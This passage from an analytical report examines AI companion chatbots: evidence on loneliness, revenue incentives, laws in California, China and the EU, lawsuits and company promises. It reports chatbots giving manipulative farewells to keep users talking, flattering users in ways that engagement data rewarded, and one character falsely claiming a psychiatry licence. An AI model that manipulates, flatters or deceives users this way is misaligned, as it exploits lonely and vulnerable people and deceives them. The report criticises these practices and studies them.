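Following people over time helps somewhat to separate cause from effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in emotional isolation, measured by a single question, but not changes on a broader measure of social connection. Feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use later. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Even the order of events can mislead, since a failing marriage might lead someone to a chatbot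 in March and leave them feeling isolated only by June.

Researchers disagree about whether lonely people gain or lose the most from companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. The study covered more than 1,000 Character.AI users, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. Differences in apps, countries or types of use might explain the contrast, and neither correlation shows whether companions affected well-being.

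Researchers in Finland compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of other groups to better estimate the app's effect. The Replika users' posts came to focus more on relationships but had more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. In interviews, 18 companion users often said they had started when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Those troubles could explain at least part of the later distress, even with a careful comparison group.

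### When a company changes a companion

In February 2023, Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users reacted as if they were grieving, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Their companions still had the same names and appearances but no longer responded the same way. Luka restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change.

OpenAI gave way faster in August 2025, when it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days of removing it. But it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Out of roughly 800 million users, that would be about 800,000 people.

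Kirk and colleagues saw a mild form of this reaction in their trial. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. At the end of the trial, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were about half as high among people who had talked to it only once, although that comparison wasn't randomised.

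Character.AI's users had less success than Replika's. Its subscription revenue kept growing after it barred under-18s from open-ended chat and after users protested its new models.

### Who has power over whom?

Attachment gives the company and its users some power over each other, but an individual user has very little. The company decides what the companion remembers, how it talks and what it costs, and the user usually can't take the relationship to a rival. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, free users who missed it had to pay to get it back.

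Users have more power when they act together, but how much depends on their share of a company's revenue. If all 800,000 remaining GPT-4o users paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year, between 1% and 2% of its consumer revenue at the time. That is more than six times Sacra's estimate of Replika's total revenue. A company with a general assistant can therefore upset its most attached users without losing much revenue, while a companion company that did so might go out of business. Young people who pay nothing have hardly any influence over either kind of company.

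A laboratory that depended on companionship revenue would be in Replika's position, but with OpenAI's costs. Its users could stop it from making their companions colder or more manipulative, but also from making them more honest. Users also tend to complain right after a change, so their complaints may be a poor guide to what they would want later. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial gradually came to like the less friendly versions, though they hadn't lost a warmer one first.

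### How much of this comes from the need for revenue?

Sales screens in companion products include a companion that shows pleasure at a purchase and memories that open an upgrade offer. These features would clearly have no purpose in a product with nothing to sell.

The evidence on farewells is more mixed. Flourish never produced a manipulative reply, and it is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time. But it is also a wellness product, which could explain the difference instead. Among the other five apps, the three that showed advertisements gave manipulative replies more often on average (43%) than the two that didn't (29%). Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it showed advertisements and had experimented in 2023 with choosing replies that kept people talking.

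The apps' choice of tactics doesn't look carefully optimised either. Pleas that the character needed the user were more common than hints at a secret, even though they kept people talking for less than half as long and made them much more likely to say they would quit. A simpler explanation for some of these replies is that the models were imitating fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters, and a character written as jealous will probably object when someone leaves. A company can profit from such replies without having planned them, so it has little reason to look for the problem.

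Models are probably growing warmer more because of how companies train them than because of whom they charge. Kirk and colleagues found the trend across 100 leading models, and a charity that trained its chatbot on users' first impressions could produce the same warmth. A company that needed those users to renew their subscriptions would find the trend harder to reverse.

The loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured doesn't seem to depend on whether the chatbot is a companion product or how it makes money. Someone who stops phoning their mother for recipes because a chatbot answers faster loses that contact whether the chatbot is free, paid for by advertisements or run by a university.

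## How far do law, liability and company policy hold the incentives in check?

California, New York and China have all adopted rules for companion chatbots, but only China's forbid companies from making adults emotionally dependent. The American laws mostly deal with disclosure, self-harm and children. A laboratory funded by adult subscribers could obey the American laws and still train its model to make those subscribers more attached to it.

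### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it probably covers general assistants like ChatGPT, which people use for much more. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*.

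Companies must tell users that they're talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An early draft of the law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to LegiPlex, a site that compares versions of bills. That rule would have protected adults too, but it isn't in the final law, which adds some compliance costs and legal risk without limiting how companies train their models or what they charge.

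California's second law, SB 1119, comes closer to the incentive. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text, published by CalMatters (2026), restricts several ways of making money from users under 18:

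| Rule for users under 18 | What it limits |
|---|---|
| One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | Hours of use |
| No push notifications, and little or no memory of earlier chats, unless a parent allows them | Return visits and renewals |
| No requests for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | Sales of extras |
| No advertising targeted with personal information from chats | Advertising revenue per hour |
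| No excessive flattery, romantic interest or claims to feel emotion | Attachment |

For the behaviour in the third and fifth rows, companies must take "reasonable measures" but don't have to guarantee success. They can still show advertisements related to something a child has expressed interest in buying during the session.

The time limit might save a company money at first, but it will become more of a burden as computing costs fall. Suppose a teenager on a free plan would otherwise talk for four hours a day. By the earlier estimates for Character.AI, losing two of those hours would save the company about $14 a year at 2026 costs, but would cost it about $6 a year if computing became 13 times cheaper.

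SB 1119 may also affect training, because it lets a company use a child's personal information from chats only for what is necessary to provide the service, keep it safe or comply with the law. Training a reward model on those chats to predict renewals seems hard to justify under that rule, though a company could argue that it was maintaining the service, and no court has ruled on the question yet.

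Adults gain little protection. A company must give all users the protections for children unless it determines their ages, so a company that checks ages can leave its adult product unchanged.

The penalties could still be large for a company with many young users. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently broke one rule for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million, which is more than Character.AI would earn in nine months at its August 2026 revenue rate.

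Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue will also need an independent child safety audit by 2029 and another every two years. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032. Based on the available figures, these include Chai, Replika and nearly every other company that sells mainly companionship. OpenAI, Google and Meta are far above the threshold.

The switch from SB 243 to SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap of six months. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Because California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, the reminder seems to lapse six months before the new limits begin.

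### New York, other states and Congress

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they're talking to a computer. These are its only protections, and they cover adults as well as children.

Laws taking effect in Oregon and Washington on January 1, 2027 restrict the use of manipulative tactics on minors, such as reward loops and messages in which a character acts as if the user were abandoning it, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). De Freitas and colleagues found similar messages in popular companion apps, and companies will still be able to send them to adults.

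The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify users' ages. Chatbots would also have to remind all users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. Banning companions for minors would reduce the number of users more than current revenue, though companies might also lose some future adult subscribers. The bill contains no comparable measure to limit adults' attachment to chatbots.

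### China's rule against dependence

China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026, and cover services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Companies must not induce "emotional dependency or addiction" by catering to users excessively, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They also must not design a service to replace real social contact. These duties protect adults too. They also cover training, because a company that rewarded its model for making people dependent would be designing the service to create dependency.

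Several of the other rules also affect revenue or the data available for training:

- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not keep talking to delay them. This would forbid the guilt-inducing farewells common in companion apps.
- Companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from chats, unless another law allows it.
- Minors can't have virtual partners or relatives, and parents must be able to restrict what their children spend.

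The two accounts differ on who gets break reminders. Latham & Watkins describes a reminder every two hours for users who show signs of dependence, while Just Security describes one for all users.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which Talkie and Xingye together earned in less than half a day in 2025. Other rules put all of a product's revenue at risk. Regulators can order a company to stop taking new users or shut down the service, and app stores must check that a company has filed a safety assessment before listing its app.

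The largest companies responded quickly. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, closed their user-made characters around the deadline. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Just Security describes users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. All three companies kept their general assistants, so they could give up companionship without losing their main product.

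ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Maoxiang's mode for minors leaves only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But the app's privacy policy said only that the company "may" check ages, and a child can register with an adult's identity number. Smaller apps also kept running, so some of the demand may have moved to other apps.

The required safety assessment covers how long people use a service but has no separate category for emotional dependence. A company could therefore file an acceptable assessment without measuring the harm the rules are meant to prevent. The rules cover services offered to the public within mainland China, so they probably don't apply to Chinese companies' overseas products, such as Talkie.

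### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A company may not sell or use AI that employs "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

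This applies to adults and could cover a model that learned manipulation in training, but significant harm is difficult to prove. A character that kept someone talking for another 90 seconds probably wouldn't meet the test, but one that persuaded a dependent user to spend their rent money might. Gradual isolation over two years would be harder to prove, since the company could point out that the user was already lonely.

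The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with $20 billion of consumer revenue, 7% is $1.4 billion, which would be a significant expense even for a frontier developer.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Limits adults' emotional dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | No |
| California SB 1119 | Signed, with most duties from July 2027 | Only where a company gives everyone the protections for children |
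| New York's companion law | In force | No |
| GUARD Act | Proposed | No |
| China's rules | In force | Yes |
| EU AI Act's manipulation ban | In force | Only where significant harm is likely |

### What the lawsuits have established

The lawsuits have produced settlements and serious allegations, but no finding that a company's training for engagement broke the law. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling made similar suits more credible, but it did not decide whether the product had caused the death. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's, on private terms.

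Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month as the settlements. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed characters to entice children, putting engagement before their wellbeing. It also alleges that children could get around the company's ban on open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. The state is suing both founders personally. This could matter to people starting a companion company, because bankruptcy protects a company's founders much less than it protects the company.

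Pennsylvania's case is narrower. A state investigator opened a free account and told a character called Emilie, described as a "doctor of psychiatry", about feeling sad and tired. Emilie offered to book an assessment, claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks the court to stop the unlicensed practice of medicine but doesn't ask for money. A win for the state would restrict characters like Emilie, but companies could still profit from users' attachment to other characters.

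States also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Those claims are still allegations.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to young people and how they made money from engagement, which is the incentive at issue here. Just Security found that, nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

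### Why a company with little money may ignore legal risk

Liability works best against companies that could afford to pay. Suppose a design would add $10 million in profit but carries a 10% chance of a $500 million judgment. A rich company would expect to lose $50 million and should reject the design. Character.AI had about $59 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy. It couldn't lose more than it had, so its expected loss would be only about $6 million, and the design would look profitable. Insurance could make it look even more profitable.

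Noam Shazeer, a Character.AI co-founder, described a similar difference in a 2023 interview quoted in Kentucky's complaint. Asked why Google hadn't released its chatbot LaMDA, he said that large companies worried about products that "can say anything", that the decision depended on weighing the risk against the possible gain, and that a startup could move faster.

A frontier laboratory has far more to lose than Character.AI did, so the threat of damages should influence it more. It also needs continued investment, and Rijo reported that lawsuits and regulators helped scare investors away from Character.AI. A legal threat can therefore cut off funding long before a court awards damages.

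Investors are more likely to react to a death that makes the news than to millions of people becoming slightly more dependent. They may even welcome the added dependence if it appears in the accounts as better retention.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they stayed, and it added break reminders to ChatGPT. When it announced advertising in January 2026, it promised that ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it wouldn't sell users' data to advertisers and that it didn't optimise for time spent.

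The promise about time doesn't cover return visits, which both subscriptions and advertising reward. OpenAI could keep it while pursuing the growth in daily users that Nick Turley's October 2025 memo called for. Keeping advertisements out of answers prevents only one kind of distortion, because the company could still earn more when people talked longer.

OpenAI has been less consistent about adult content. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that verified adults could get erotica from ChatGPT that December. OpenAI then postponed the feature to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March. It could forgo the income because most of its revenue came from other uses. A laboratory that depended on companionship revenue would find it harder to turn down what may be the clearest source of demand.

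Anthropic has made the strongest commitments. In the constitution it uses in training to describe how Claude should behave, it says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone's wellbeing is. In February 2026 Anthropic also promised to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that they would create an incentive to prolong conversations. It did not rule out reversing this decision, but promised to explain its reasons if it did.

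These commitments cost Anthropic relatively little revenue while businesses supply about 80% of it. They would be much harder to keep if most of its money came from people who might cancel when Claude became less flattering. Even the constitution can't guarantee how Claude behaves, since a model may learn something different from what its developer wrote.

Meta has changed its policies after bad publicity. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls. But since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in most countries, so a chat can earn Meta money even if no advertisement appears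 in it.

xAI built a reward for attachment into its product. Ani, one of Grok's companions, kept a score of its affection for the user, and a higher score unlocked more sexual content. The early draft of SB 243 might have restricted that kind of design for everyone.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can see whether an app shows advertisements, makes it hard to cancel or sends a notification after a day's absence. Anthropic's promise about advertising is therefore easy to check. OpenAI's promise about answers is harder to check, but researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the replies. Researchers can also test how characters respond to a goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

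Outsiders can't see which signals a company used in training, how heavily it weighted them, or why it chose one version of a model over another. A promise not to optimise for time spent mostly concerns these decisions. The public learned how usage figures had influenced the choice of the sycophantic GPT-4o only because OpenAI published a partial account and employees talked to reporters.

Competition makes such promises harder to keep. If one company makes its companion less clingy and loses subscribers to a rival, it gives up revenue while many of those people still use a clingy product. A law that binds both companies removes that disadvantage if it also covers the small apps users might move to.

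### Proposals that act on the incentive

An auditor of training signals would examine decisions that outsiders can't see. The auditor could take 1,000 pairs of equally well-written replies, one frank and one flattering, and count how often the company's reward model preferred the flattering one. If the count rose from 450 to 700 after the company added renewal data to training, that data would be pushing the model towards flattery. The auditor would also need records of A/B tests, because a company could stop training on renewal data and still use the tests to choose the most flattering version.

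SB 1119 is a starting point because auditors will get all the documents they reasonably need. But the audits cover only child safety, the public will see only a high-level summary, and the state attorney general needs a reason to request the full report. In an interview in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), researcher Xin Yanyan similarly calls for turning China's broad principles into product requirements that auditors can check.

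The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies holding personal data to design products against their users' best interests. For a companion, the duty could cover a farewell message that keeps people talking without pleasing them, even if no legislator had banned that tactic specifically. It would be much harder to apply to a companion's memory, which makes the product both better and harder to leave. A court would have to decide which effect mattered more for very different users, and companies might respond by removing useful features, as some did in China.

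A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would bar manipulative engagement features from companion products unless an adult user specifically turned them on. An adult who wanted a jealous character in a drama could still have one. Companies could easily evade the rule if they put the choice on an inviting welcome screen and most users accepted.

Governments could also require companies to publish retention figures, but high retention can come from satisfaction or dependence. Suppose two apps each keep 60% of their subscribers for a year, but 80% of the heaviest users of one say they're happy with how much they use it, compared with only 40% for the other. Publishing both figures would reveal this difference, while publishing retention alone might mainly help the more addictive app attract investors.

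Limits on monthly spending would be easier to enforce, because payment records would show whether a company complied. The limits would also make frontier research harder to fund. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 317 million subscribers, a $30 monthly limit removed a fifth of revenue. The limit would not affect the $10 subscription, so the company would still have a reason to make that subscription hard to give up.
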